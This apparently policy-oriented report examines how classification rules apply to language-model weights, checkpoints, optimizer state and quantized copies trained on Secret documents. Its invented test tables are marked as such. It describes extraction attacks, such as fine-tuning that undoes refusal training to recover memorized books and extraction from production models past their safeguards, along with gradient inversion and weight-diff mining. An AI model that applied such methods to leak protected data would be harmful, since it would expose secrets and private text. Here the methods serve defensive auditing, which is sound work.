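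Another of their experiments used biased coins. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 80% of the time from one that does so 70% of the time, so a few training examples could not have revealed the answer. The models were not very accurate in absolute terms, but the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all 8 copies of GPT-4 by comparing the probabilities that the models gave to each answer. A reviewer who reads only a model's most likely answer could miss a relationship that its probabilities reveal.

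The models could often write down a simple rule such as x + 14 after training on its inputs and outputs, but they struggled with more complex formulas. They did poorly, though better than chance, when the data mixed two unnamed rules. The researchers thought that models of the time were unlikely to show this ability where it would matter for safety, because real cases would need much more complex inference. They had also built each dataset to teach one narrow task, whereas real documents are full of irrelevant material. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so newer models may do better still.

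Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt instead of training on them. This worked less well, and for the hidden cities it essentially failed. Pasting a sample of the documents into the base model therefore will not show a reviewer what a model learned in training.

Betley, Cocola and colleagues later found a related effect in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*. They fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless details that matched Hitler's biography without uniquely identifying him, and it adopted his persona. The mix of documents also matters. Earlier studies summarized in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that models absorb more from sources that their other training data supports than from sources it contradicts.

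Some secrets depend on a chain of two facts rather than a pattern across hundreds. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) gives the example of a model that has learned who someone's mother is and, separately, where the mother was born. To say where that person's mother was born, the model has to link the two facts through the mother, whom researchers call the bridge.

Models are bad at combining facts when they must answer immediately. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of different model designs on questions about people's years of birth. Every model scored at least 99.1% when the answer took one step. When the answer depended on a second person, most did little better than random guessing. Only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers, the standard design, reached about 50%, after training on a trillion tokens. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed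 most of their advantage over guessing.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces the problem to the model's layers, which process the text one after another. Models succeeded when the second step resembled what they had practiced in training, and always failed when it did not. In the failures, the lower layers had correctly identified the bridge, but the upper layers had mostly learned to output facts rather than reason with them. Training the model in a way that let it reuse its reasoning circuitry improved the results substantially. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that models can learn the skill, but only with a lot of training data.

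These failures do not rule out classification by compilation, because the tests did not allow written reasoning and someone who has the weights can allow it. A model that can recall both facts can write down the mother's name and then recall her birthplace. Testers should let a model reason at length before they record that it cannot state a relationship.

### Whether every large model would qualify

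Under the order, an official who classifies a model by compilation must identify a particular relationship and describe the damage from disclosing it. A model trained on enough public text can connect almost any two subjects, but a general claim that it could probably work out something sensitive does not meet these requirements.

The drawback of that reply is that an agency could release a model that reveals a relationship no one has thought of. Nobody can list every answer a model might give, and a relationship that officials have not identified stays unclassified. The agency can still test for the secrets it already knows about. Its classification guides list them, and testers can turn the relevant entries into questions. If the model answers one correctly without help, the guide already covers the relationship and no new compilation decision is necessary.

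The official should also consider whether secrecy is still possible. The Department of Defense's manual has officials ask whether classifying information would protect it effectively, and whether a capability is "susceptible to data aggregation from artificial intelligence". If a public model can work out the same relationship from public web pages, classifying the agency's checkpoint would achieve little, though the agency might still want to hide its confirmation that the relationship is real.

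American courts have debated a similar idea for decades, the mosaic theory, under which the government may withhold a harmless-looking fact because an adversary could combine it with others. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War wanted to know whether the NSA had intercepted their messages. A federal appeals court in Washington let the government refuse to confirm or deny it, comparing intelligence work to building a mosaic. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), which let the agency withhold the names of researchers who had worked on MKULTRA, its program of experiments on controlling human behavior.

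After the attacks of September 11, 2001, judges disagreed about how broadly the theory applied. In 2002, one federal appeals court refused to let the government close deportation hearings on this basis, partly because the government could use the same argument to close any hearing. Another upheld the closures that year. In 2003, the appeals court in Washington let the Justice Department withhold the names of people it had detained during its investigation of the attacks.

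In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), the legal scholar David Pozen accepted that adversaries can assemble secrets from harmless pieces of information. But he objected that agencies used the theory in ways that nobody could disprove. A judge cannot show that no adversary has the missing pieces. Pozen argued that courts should examine such claims more closely. Supporters of judicial deference answer that intelligence agencies have more of the relevant information than judges do, and that explaining the danger in open court could reveal the secret.

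Section 1.7(e) is narrower than the mosaic theory. It leaves the individual items unclassified and protects only what the collection reveals, which an official can examine and describe. If an agency classified a checkpoint because somebody might combine its answers with unknown outside data, it would be relying on the mosaic theory, and Pozen's criticism would apply.

### The 12 early checkpoints

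Suppose the unclassified text in the invented example includes hotel bookings for a Navy contractor's crew and public notices closing the water near a submarine base. Each notice gives a few hours' warning that a submarine is leaving, and no document connects the notices to the bookings. But in all 60 departures the records cover, the submarine leaves nine days after the crew checks in. An adversary who knew this could watch the hotel and have a ship waiting.

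Testers put 50 differently worded questions to several versions of the model about how long after the crew's arrival the submarine leaves. They let it reason in writing, but do not give it the records. As a control, they ask the same questions about other bases, where nine days is the wrong answer. These results are invented:

| Version | Answers "nine days" for this base | Answers "nine days" for other bases |
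|---|---|---|
| Original open-weight model | 2 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Checkpoint at step 4,000 | 5 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Checkpoint at step 8,000 | 19 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Checkpoint at step 12,000 | 41 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

The checkpoint at step 4,000 appears to do no better than chance. The one at step 8,000 is wrong more often than right, but it may still reveal the secret, because a user could ask repeatedly and take the most common answer. A real model might need many more than 60 departures to learn the pattern, since Treutlein and colleagues used thousands of examples for each hidden city.

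The engineer should protect the checkpoints that reveal the interval and refer them to the official. If the official classifies the interval as Secret and adds it to the guide, the checkpoints at steps 8,000 and 12,000 also become Secret, and testers then have to check the ones in between. Each booking and notice remains unclassified on its own.

Whether the checkpoint at step 4,000 is classified by compilation depends on which reading is used. If only what a user can recover from the weights counts, the checkpoint is not classified on this ground. If the training set is the compilation, the checkpoint may be Secret, provided that both kinds of record had entered training by that step. If the original open-weight model had already answered "nine days" 41 times, the agency could not classify the publisher's file, although it could try to protect its own confirmation of the pattern.

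Suppose instead that the submarine's departures have no connection to the hotel bookings. The 12 checkpoints were trained on just as many documents, but no official can state a relationship whose disclosure would cause damage, so none of the 12 is classified by compilation.

The agency may still be able to restrict an unclassified checkpoint as controlled unclassified information. The Department of Defense's manual allows this for unclassified classification guides, whose entries may together identify critical information. Applying the same reasoning to a checkpoint would be an inference, and the checkpoint would have to fit one of the categories of controlled unclassified information.

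### Training on half of the collection

If engineers start again from the original open-weight model and train it on half of the documents, the new model's classification depends on which half they use. Leaving out all the hotel bookings removes the relationship, unless the open-weight model already learned about them from another source. The classification stays the same if the engineers instead leave out an equal number of documents on other subjects.

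A random half of the documents is harder to judge. If the secret depends on two particular documents, the chance that the half contains both is about one in four, and if it depends on ten, the chance that it contains them all is about one in a thousand. The submarine pattern is more likely to survive because many pairs of records show it. A random half would contain both the booking and the notice for about 15 of the 60 departures, which would probably be enough for an analyst to spot the constant nine-day gap. Testing would be needed to show whether the model had learned it.

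The marking rules address part of this problem by requiring the instructions that accompany a compilation to explain when its portions are not classified. Here the instructions could state that neither the bookings alone nor the notices alone form a classified compilation. They should also require the reviewer to check which weights the engineers started from, because a model that starts from the checkpoint at step 12,000 may be able to output the nine-day interval before its new training on either set of documents begins.

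## Measuring what a model retains of its training data

In the invented example, the reviewer knows that Secret reports went into the final model's training, but not whether anyone can extract them. Tests can partly answer that question. Researchers developed most of these tests for disputes over privacy and copyright, so the evidence concerns novels, web pages and phone numbers rather than intelligence reports.

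If a tester extracts a passage of a Secret report from the model without having typed it in, the weights must hold the passage, and the model file takes the report's classification. If the tester extracts nothing, either the model does not hold the report or the search was inadequate, and the tester cannot tell which. A reviewer can order four kinds of test, all of which have this asymmetry to some degree.

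| Test | What the tester needs | What success shows | What failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted markers | Unique strings added before training begins | How readily this training run memorized such text | That the run rarely memorized text like the markers |
| Extraction by prompting | The reports and, ideally, the model's probabilities for each token | The weights hold the passage | That this search did not find it |
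| Membership inference | The candidate document and, for the strongest version, many comparison models | The document was probably in the training data | Very little |
| Active reconstruction | The weights, the candidate document and computing power for more training | The document was probably in the training data | Little |

### Getting training text back out

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that OpenAI's GPT-2 could reproduce training text verbatim, even though its average error was only about 10% lower on training text than on unseen text. Many researchers had assumed that large models would not leak training text because this difference was so small. The team generated text with GPT-2, selected 1,800 samples that looked memorized, and confirmed with the model's creators that more than 600 were verbatim training text.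 Some contained people's names and phone numbers, and some of the strings had appeared in only one training document.

Later researchers measured how likely a model is to produce a passage, as well as whether it can. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated its chance of producing exactly the next 50:

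chance of the passage = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives to the correct first token, p₂ is the probability of the correct second token after that, and so on. The product shrinks quickly, so a model that gives every correct token a 90% probability has only about a 0.5% chance of producing all 50. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if its chance was at least 0.1%, which requires a typical probability of about 87% per token.

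They checked this threshold on books published after the models were trained, which the models could not have memorized. In one 2025 novel, every passage except the copyright notice and some popular quotations had less than one chance in a quadrillion of being generated. The 0.1% threshold is therefore very cautious, and the results almost certainly undercount what the models had memorized.

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the same size as the final model in the invented example, could complete only about 0.6% of passages chosen at random from a large collection of books in its training data. But it had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96% of the first Harry Potter book, compared with less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel in the same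 collection. Given only the opening words of the Harry Potter book, it produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book.

A low average is therefore weak evidence about any particular report. A model that completes 0.6% of randomly sampled passages might still retain one entire report, which is enough to classify the file.

However, a model can complete a passage without leaking classified information. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, but the model could still complete parts of one such book where the author quoted the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Secret reports also quote newspapers and reuse standard headings. Before counting a passage, the reviewer should check that it contains classified information and that the model could not have learned it from a public source.

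The reviewer has unusually good controls for this, because the original open-weight model and the checkpoint at step 12,000 both predate the Secret reports. Suppose testers try 1,000 passages from the reports on three versions of the model, with these invented results:

| Version | Passages completed | Completed passages with classified content |
|---|---|---|
| Original open-weight model | 9 | 0 |
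| Checkpoint at step 12,000 | 11 | 0 |
| Final model | 31 | 4 |

The 11 passages the checkpoint completes are headings and press quotations. The model completes the four classified passages only after training on the reports begins, so the final model is Secret, or higher if any of those passages is. The other 969 passages remain unresolved.

Memorization is harder to establish for short facts than for long passages, because a model can work out or guess a short answer. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model can answer an addition problem it has never seen, so a correct answer does not by itself prove memorization. If the secret is that a ship sails on a Tuesday, a model that guesses the day at random will be right one time in seven. It is much less likely to produce fifty consecutive tokens of unusual text by luck.

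### Repetition, model size and prompt length

Repetition is hard to study in ordinary models, because a sentence that appears often may also be easy to predict. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by inserting book passages, biographies and test questions into their own training data. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

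The risk of memorization depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the training set. When a password appeared only once, the models memorized it better from the smaller set than from the larger one. They could also forget sensitive text that appeared only early in training. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive text with more data and placing it early in training.

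In the example, by contrast, the agency trained on its Secret reports in the last 8,000 steps, with no later training to displace them. The total size of the original model's training set also offers limited reassurance, because the agency's additional training was much smaller and more concentrated.

Larger models usually memorize more. Carlini and colleagues found this in GPT-2, and Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized far more than the 8-billion-parameter version. There are exceptions for individual books. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model could reliably complete slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than the 70-billion-parameter Llama could, although both figures were below 0.3%. Small models should therefore be tested too.

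Prompt length can greatly change the result. Llama 3.1 70B could complete passages covering about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when prompted with 50 tokens of the book, and nearly 80% when prompted with 800. The gains then began to level off, and some passages in the books tested could not be completed however long the prompt was.

Testers should use long prompts, such as 800 tokens of a Secret report, because an adversary who lacks the full report may still have part of it. Agencies release documents with the sensitive paragraphs blacked out, and an adversary could use the visible text around a gap as the prompt. Long prompts are especially important for reports that the agency has already released in part.

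### When the search finds nothing

Developers often train commercial models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, which can hide how much a model has memorized. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 81 copyrighted books, and it never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. After further training on other text, GPT-4o and two other leading models reproduced as much as 85% to 90% of some books, including single passages of more than 460 words. The further training did not include the recovered books, so their text must already have been in the weights.

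Liu and colleagues also compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The base version readily reproduced the books, but the version trained to follow instructions hardly did. Further training brought most of the text back. A test of a chat assistant can therefore miss text that its weights contain, and anyone who obtains the weights can train them further.

Safeguards on commercial products can also fail. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3.

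What a failed search can show is also limited by the methods available at the time. If a reviewer had cleared GPT-4o in 2025 because it never produced more than 26 consecutive words, the 2026 results would have overturned the decision. A test record should give the date, the version of the weights, the prompt lengths and the methods, so that a later reviewer knows what to repeat.

Planted markers make a failed search more informative, because the tester knows which markers went into training and can measure how much of them the search recovers. The agency has to add them before training starts, so the reviewer cannot order this test for an existing model without retraining it. The number of times each marker is repeated should also vary, as in the work by Wei and colleagues, because some secrets appear in the training data more often than others.

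Suppose the agency had planted 300 markers once each and the testers recovered none. The true recovery rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). A model that memorized Secret reports at that rate would retain 50 of the 5,000 in its training mix. Markers made of random characters may also behave differently from reports, which share facts and phrases with one another.

### Judging whether a document was in the training data

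An agency may not know what data a model was trained on, perhaps because it kept no inventory or a contractor supplied the weights. Membership inference estimates whether a particular document was in the training data. In the strongest versions, testers measure how well the model predicts the document, then compare that with how well other models predict it, some trained on the document and some not.

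Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 comparison models to find out how well a test for training-set membership can work. They scored the test by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training document above a random document from outside the training set. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Under realistic training conditions, the score stayed below 0.7. It rose when the models were trained on the same data repeatedly, from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten in one experiment. Documents used late in training were also easier to detect.

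Texts that the test correctly identified as training data were still hard to extract from the model. Of the 1,000 texts that the test ranked as most likely to be training data, 713 were, but the researchers could not extract any of them with meaningful probability. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Reliable evidence that a Secret report was in the training data is enough to classify the weights if the agency presumes that a model trained on the report inherits its classification. Otherwise, the evidence is only a reason to look harder for classified content that someone could recover. Either way, a membership test adds little if the agency has a complete inventory of the training data, as it should for the final model.

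Positive results are also less reliable when few of the candidate documents were in the training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that, under such conditions, the precision of the test Hayes and colleagues used fell substantially from near-perfect for models that generalized well. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 documents, of which 100 were in the training data. If the test flags 20 of those and 1% of the other 9,900 (99 documents), only 20 of the 119 flagged documents, or about 17%, were in the training data.

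Morris and colleagues predict that simple membership tests do no better than chance on an average document in most modern models, because those models train on so much text. Secret reports added at the end of training may be easier to detect, because they are not average documents.

In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (February 2026), Yin, Morris and colleagues had more success with a method that changes the weights. Their Active Data Reconstruction Attack trains a copy of the model further and rewards it for producing text like the candidate document. Rebuilding the text should be easier for a model that has seen it before. In the table, a score of 50 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect.

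| Training data to detect | Active reconstruction | Best test without further training |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 60.6 | 54.3 |
| Books | 78.4 | 73.6 |
| Scientific papers | 92.4 | 81.5 |
| Competition mathematics problems, 2021 to 2024 | 85.9 | 78.3 |
| Olympiad mathematics problems | 70.5 | 70.3 |

Some of the higher scores may be misleading. The scientific papers and competition problems outside the training data were newer than those in it, and a test can score well by separating older text from newer text without detecting memorization. Hayes and colleagues identify this problem in earlier research. Yin and colleagues used a Wikipedia collection designed to minimize the date difference and split the olympiad problems at random. The scores on these two datasets, 60.6 and 70.5, are therefore probably better guides to what a reviewer could expect.

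The method is better at detecting text than at reconstructing it. For the scientific papers, the model's attempts contained on average 5.0% of the short phrases in the original text, compared with 2.4% without the further training. The tester also needs the candidate document, so the method cannot find a secret that nobody thought to test for.

The test copy may learn some of the Secret text during active reconstruction, because the rewards depend on that text. Yin and colleagues designed the rewards to limit this, but the agency should still protect the copy as Secret. If the copy produces a Secret passage, that alone does not prove that the original model held it.

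### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy approaches the problem from the other direction, by limiting during training how much the model can depend on any one record. The usual definition is:

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A is the training procedure, which adds random noise. D and D′ are two training sets that differ in one record. S is any set of possible trained models, such as those that complete a certain sentence with the name of a covert source. The inequality must hold for every such pair of training sets and every S.

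ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can multiply the probability of any outcome. When ε is zero, the record has no effect, and larger values allow more influence. δ (delta) is a small amount by which the probability may exceed that limit. Developers normally set δ well below one divided by the number of records. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the stricter definition, in which δ is zero.

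Suppose ε is 1 and, without a particular report, training has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that completes the sentence with the source's name. Adding the report can raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in a million, plus δ. This limit holds against any method an adversary might use, present or future, which a failed search cannot guarantee. But developers have to build the guarantee into training, since they can't add it to the final model, and doing so usually makes the model less accurate and slower to train.

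The guarantee weakens quickly when several records contain the same secret, because the limit for a group of k records is kε. If ε is 1 and 14 reports name the source, the multiplier is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. A one-in-a-million chance multiplied by 1.2 million is more than 100%, so the formula no longer limits the probability.

Information stays just as sensitive when many documents repeat it. Brown and colleagues give the example of the Panama Papers, leaked financial records that more than 300 journalists discussed privately for about a year before publication. A model trained on their emails might have learned the subject of the investigation even if no single email had much influence on it. The name of a classified program may also appear in hundreds of reports. Removing duplicates would not stop a model from learning the name, because the reports would differ in wording.

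The agency could instead treat all reports about one program as a single record. That would restore the guarantee for the program's secrets, but training would need more noise, and someone would have to find every document that mentions those secrets. Brown and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably identify everywhere a secret appears in ordinary text. They also note that models often leak less than the formula allows, so a weak guarantee is not evidence of a leak.

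If developers trained a model with differential privacy, a reviewer should ask for ε, δ and the definition of a record. If a record was one sentence, the guarantee may not cover a whole report.

### How much the final model could hold

Morris and colleagues estimated the maximum amount that a model can memorize. They trained small models on random strings, which have no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can only predict them by memorizing them. Each string contained 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random choice among 2,048 options carries 11 bits of information, so each string carried 704 bits. The researchers then calculated:

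bits memorized = bits needed to record the strings without the model − bits needed with the model

As they added strings, the total rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Applied to the final model in the example, the estimate gives:

70 billion parameters × 3.6 bits = 252 billion bits

252 billion bits ÷ 8 = 31.5 billion bytes, or 31.5 gigabytes

The results for individual models support the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters memorized 25.1 million bits, or about 3.7 bits per parameter. A caption in the paper gives that model's capacity as 23.9 megabytes, which is probably an error for megabits, because 23.9 megabytes would be about 28 bits per parameter and each parameter has only 16.

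The estimate is much less certain at 70 billion parameters, because the largest models in the capacity experiments had only about 20 million, 3,500 times fewer than the final model. The estimate also depends on the method used. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, measured using invented facts, which would give 17.5 gigabytes for the final model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and found 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter, which would give about 7 gigabytes.

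Capacity covers everything the weights retain, including whatever the original open-weight model memorized before the agency downloaded it, so none of these figures is the amount of Secret text in the model. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorized individual passages less once the data exceeded their capacity, and relied more on general patterns.

The model has more than enough capacity to hold the reports, but that does not show that they are in the weights. If the 5,000 Secret reports average 12 kilobytes each, they total 60 megabytes, or about 0.2% of 31.5 gigabytes. The estimate could rule out full retention only if the Secret text were too large to fit even after compression, and the model could still have retained part of it.

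## Marking checkpoints, exact copies and quantized versions

In the invented tests, the final model completed four classified passages from the Secret reports, so the reviewer must mark it at least Secret. The reviewer next marks the files closest to it: exact copies, the other 19 checkpoints, the by-products that training left on disk, and the 4-bit copy.

### Exact copies and format conversions

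An exact copy keeps all of the parent's markings, including the classifier's name and the declassification date, because the White House's order excludes duplication from derivative classification. *Derivative Classification*, a chapter of an older Department of Defense regulation, similarly excluded "mechanically reproducing" classified material.

Engineers can confirm that a copy is exact by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short strings that software computes from each file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing even one bit produces a different hash.

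Converting a file to another format changes its hash even if every weight stays the same. An engineer might split the 140 GB file into 30 pieces or repack it for a different program. A reasonable test is whether the engineer can reverse the conversion and recover a file with the parent's hash. If so, the converted file is a reproduction and keeps the parent's markings. This test is an inference from the word "reproduction" and does not appear in the rules.

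Storing 16-bit weights as 32-bit numbers passes the test, because each weight has an exact 32-bit equivalent. Converting between the two common 16-bit formats may fail it, because the software may have to change some weights: one format covers a wider range and the other has finer steps. The reviewer should treat a file that fails as the same information in a new form. Its classification level will almost certainly stay the same, but a derivative classifier has to make that decision and be identified by name as the person who made it.

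### Sorting checkpoints by what the model had seen

For each checkpoint, the reviewer compares the step when it was saved with the step when classified data first entered training. In the example, the first Secret report entered after step 12,000. The 12 checkpoints from steps 1,000 to 12,000 came before it, so the training data gives no reason to classify them. The 8 from steps 13,000 to 20,000, including the final model, came after it and should be marked Secret.

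This division depends on a log of which documents the model was trained on at each step. Training software usually shuffles documents, so if the agency had mixed the Secret reports in with everything else from the start, even the first checkpoint could have been trained on some of them. An engineer can reconstruct a shuffled order from the document list, the software version and the random seed (the number that determines the shuffle). If any of these is missing, the reviewer should presume that all 20 checkpoints were trained on classified data.

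Restarts can also make step labels ambiguous. Suppose the run crashes at step 14,300, and engineers restart it from step 10,000 with the Secret reports already in the training data. The folder may then hold two checkpoints labeled "step 12,000", and only the one saved before the crash was trained without the reports.

Classified text may also have entered the training data earlier than the log shows, if someone filed a Secret report in an unclassified folder or summarized one without marking the summary. Engineers can search the text from the first 12,000 steps for long passages that also appear in the Secret reports. This would catch a misfiled report but probably miss a paraphrased summary.

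Even an accurate log can only show whether a checkpoint is classified because of its training data. The checkpoints at steps 8,000 and 12,000 could still be classified by compilation if they reveal the submarine's nine-day interval. If a guide classifies a capability, testers also have to check whether each early checkpoint already has it. They should test every checkpoint that the agency wants to release, because performance sometimes dips between checkpoints. They could find the first of the 12 checkpoints to have the capability in at most four tests, by halving the range each time, but this is reliable only if the capability never declines during training.

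### Memorized text can disappear and return

The first exposed checkpoint, at step 13,000, had only 1,000 steps of training on the mix, but for some reports it may be less safe than the final model. Wei and colleagues found that when test passages appeared only in the first quarter of training, checkpoints saved along the way had memorized them better than the final model, which forgot them. If a report entered training at step 12,100, memorization of it could fade for 900 steps before the first exposed checkpoint and for 7,900 before the final model.

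Text can also become extractable long after the model last saw it. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on text containing email addresses that each appeared only once. They saved a checkpoint after every 10% of training and tried to extract addresses from each checkpoint with 25,000 prompts. They could not extract some addresses at first but did extract them from a later checkpoint, and these made up as much as a third of memorization in their experiments. Other addresses stopped being extractable and later became extractable again.

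The cause was usually later text that resembled the address, such as another address with the same first name. When the researchers removed the overlapping text and repeated the training, all but 10 of the 177 delayed addresses stopped being extractable. Secret reports on one subject share names and phrases, so training on a later report could similarly make an earlier one extractable. Borkar and colleagues recommend that audits cover all the data a model has been trained on, including data from earlier stages.

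Some memorization starts very early in training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines Pythia, a family of open models with public training data and checkpoints. Within the first 1% of training, passages that the 1-billion-parameter model eventually memorized became easier for it to predict than comparison passages. Almost half of the memorized passages were extractable by the halfway point. Passages that appeared five times or fewer suffered less interference from other training data than heavily repeated ones did. But the researchers chose passages that the finished model had memorized, so their results do not show how often a model learns a rare passage and then forgets it.

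A reviewer also cannot reliably predict which reports a model will memorize. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on how models change during training, describes this as an open problem. Earlier researchers tried to predict memorization from smaller or partly trained models and concluded that their method was insufficient.

All eight checkpoints should therefore start at the classification level of the reports they were trained on, and a clean test result for one should not be used to lower the level of another. Testers should also record the hardware and software they used. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce about 10% to 20% of the passages that earlier researchers had extracted from the same models, probably because of small numerical differences between the two setups.

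### Optimizer state, gradients and logs

The 140 GB figure for a checkpoint covers only the weights. To resume training, engineers also need the optimizer state, the running record that the software uses to decide how far to move each weight. The widely used Adam method keeps two running averages per weight:

m = β₁ × previous m + (1 − β₁) × gradient

v = β₂ × previous v + (1 − β₂) × gradient²

β₁ and β₂ are fixed numbers slightly below 1. If β₁ is 0.9, a gradient from 20 steps ago counts about 12% as much as the newest one, so m mostly reflects the last few dozen batches. At four bytes per average, the optimizer state for the final model takes up 560 GB, four times as much as the weights.

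Gradients can reveal the text that produced them. Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, reconstructed text from a gradient averaged over a batch. Their method uses the gradient to identify tokens the batch probably contained, assembles them into candidate sentences, and then looks for a small set of sentences whose gradients add up to the one observed. It recovered meaningful text from batches of up to 128 passages, on models with up to 8 billion parameters. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) also recovered a substantial amount of private text from batches of 64 to 128, though it recovered less as the batches grew.

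These batches were small. Li and Li cut each passage to 512 tokens, so a batch of 128 held at most about 65,000 tokens, compared with about 2 million in a Pythia batch. Both tests also used the gradients themselves, whereas an optimizer stores averages that mix gradients from many batches. Recovering a Secret report from the final model's optimizer state would probably be much harder, but nobody has shown that it is impossible. The reviewer should give saved gradients and optimizer state the same marking as the checkpoint they belong to, and engineers should delete them once they no longer need to resume training.

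The choice of optimizer may also affect how much training data the weights leak. Habani and Refael (2026), in *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, tried to reconstruct training images from the weights of small models. Reconstruction was less successful for models trained with Adam than for those trained with SGD or Muon. This is a reason to record the optimizer, but it is too little evidence to justify a lower marking for a language model.

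Logs vary more, and the reviewer should mark each one for what it contains. A graph of the average error reveals almost nothing about any report. But many logs include document titles or samples of the model's writing, which may themselves be classified. Some record the model's error on each document over time. Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, used such records to identify the training examples most exposed to membership inference, without training any comparison models. An adversary with such a log would know which reports to look for first.

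### What two versions reveal together

Engineers sometimes save space by storing only the difference between two checkpoints' weights. If the checkpoint at step 12,000 is unclassified and the one at step 13,000 is Secret, anyone with the earlier checkpoint can add the difference to it and recover the later one. The difference file should therefore be marked Secret, like the later checkpoint.

An adversary who has both versions can also compare their behavior. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, scored a phrase by how much more likely each of its tokens became after an update:

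score = (q₁ − p₁) + (q₂ − p₂) + … + (qₙ − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the old model's probability for the first token, q₁ is the new model's, and so on. Searching for the highest-scoring phrases requires only these probabilities, not knowledge of the training data.

In one test, the researchers trained a model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it with 940 added messages from a newsgroup about the Middle East. A comparison of the original and retrained models, prompted with the word "Turkey", returned "Turkey searched an American plane" as its second result. The phrase appeared six times in the messages and never in the comments. A search of the retrained model alone did not return it in the top 10,000 results. In other tests, the method recovered planted sentences that were made of rare words and accounted for 0.0001% of the training tokens.

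Adding harmless data to the update did not reliably hide the private text. Training afterwards on more public data worked better, reducing one planted sentence's score from 3.27 to 0.26 out of a possible 5. But an adversary who obtained the version from before that training could still use the higher score.

These models were tiny by current standards, but later researchers have found similar leaks in larger ones. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version to choose public documents that would move the weights in the same direction. These documents are substitutes for the training data, and the method does not recover the original text. A news classifier trained on them was 80% accurate, compared with about 66% when trained on random documents and 88% when trained on the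 real data.

The subject of the training data is easier to recover. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on ordinary web text and counted which tokens fine-tuning had made more likely. For a model trained on false facts about cake baking and computer code, the list included "Cake" and the Chinese word for baking. Another group of tokens, almost entirely capital letters, came from the headings of the training documents. The method still worked when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as text on the subject. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes a way to list the words that an update promotes without running any text through the model. This second method uses only the last layer's weights, so it would miss an update that left the relevant part of that layer unchanged.

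A comparison could thus reveal which country an agency is studying even if no report can be recovered, which matters if the link to a mission is classified. This risk also complicates releasing the checkpoint at step 12,000. That file contains no Secret text, but it is a better basis for comparison than the public open-weight model because only Secret-phase training separates it from the checkpoint at step 13,000. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) found that having an early checkpoint also strengthens membership tests of the final model. The agency can leave the early checkpoint unclassified and still decide not to publish it, and it should avoid storing the two versions where one theft would expose both.

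### Why a 4-bit copy is not a redacted copy

The 4-bit copy is 35 GB, down from 140 GB for the final model, because it stores each weight less precisely. Suppose one group of weights ranges from −0.08 to 0.07. The software can use 16 levels spaced 0.01 apart, so it stores a weight of 0.0234 as 0.02. It rounds every weight in the group this way, whatever the weight helps the model remember, so it doesn't single out secret information for removal as someone redacting a report would. The copy's 35 GB is also still far more than enough space for 60 megabytes of reports.

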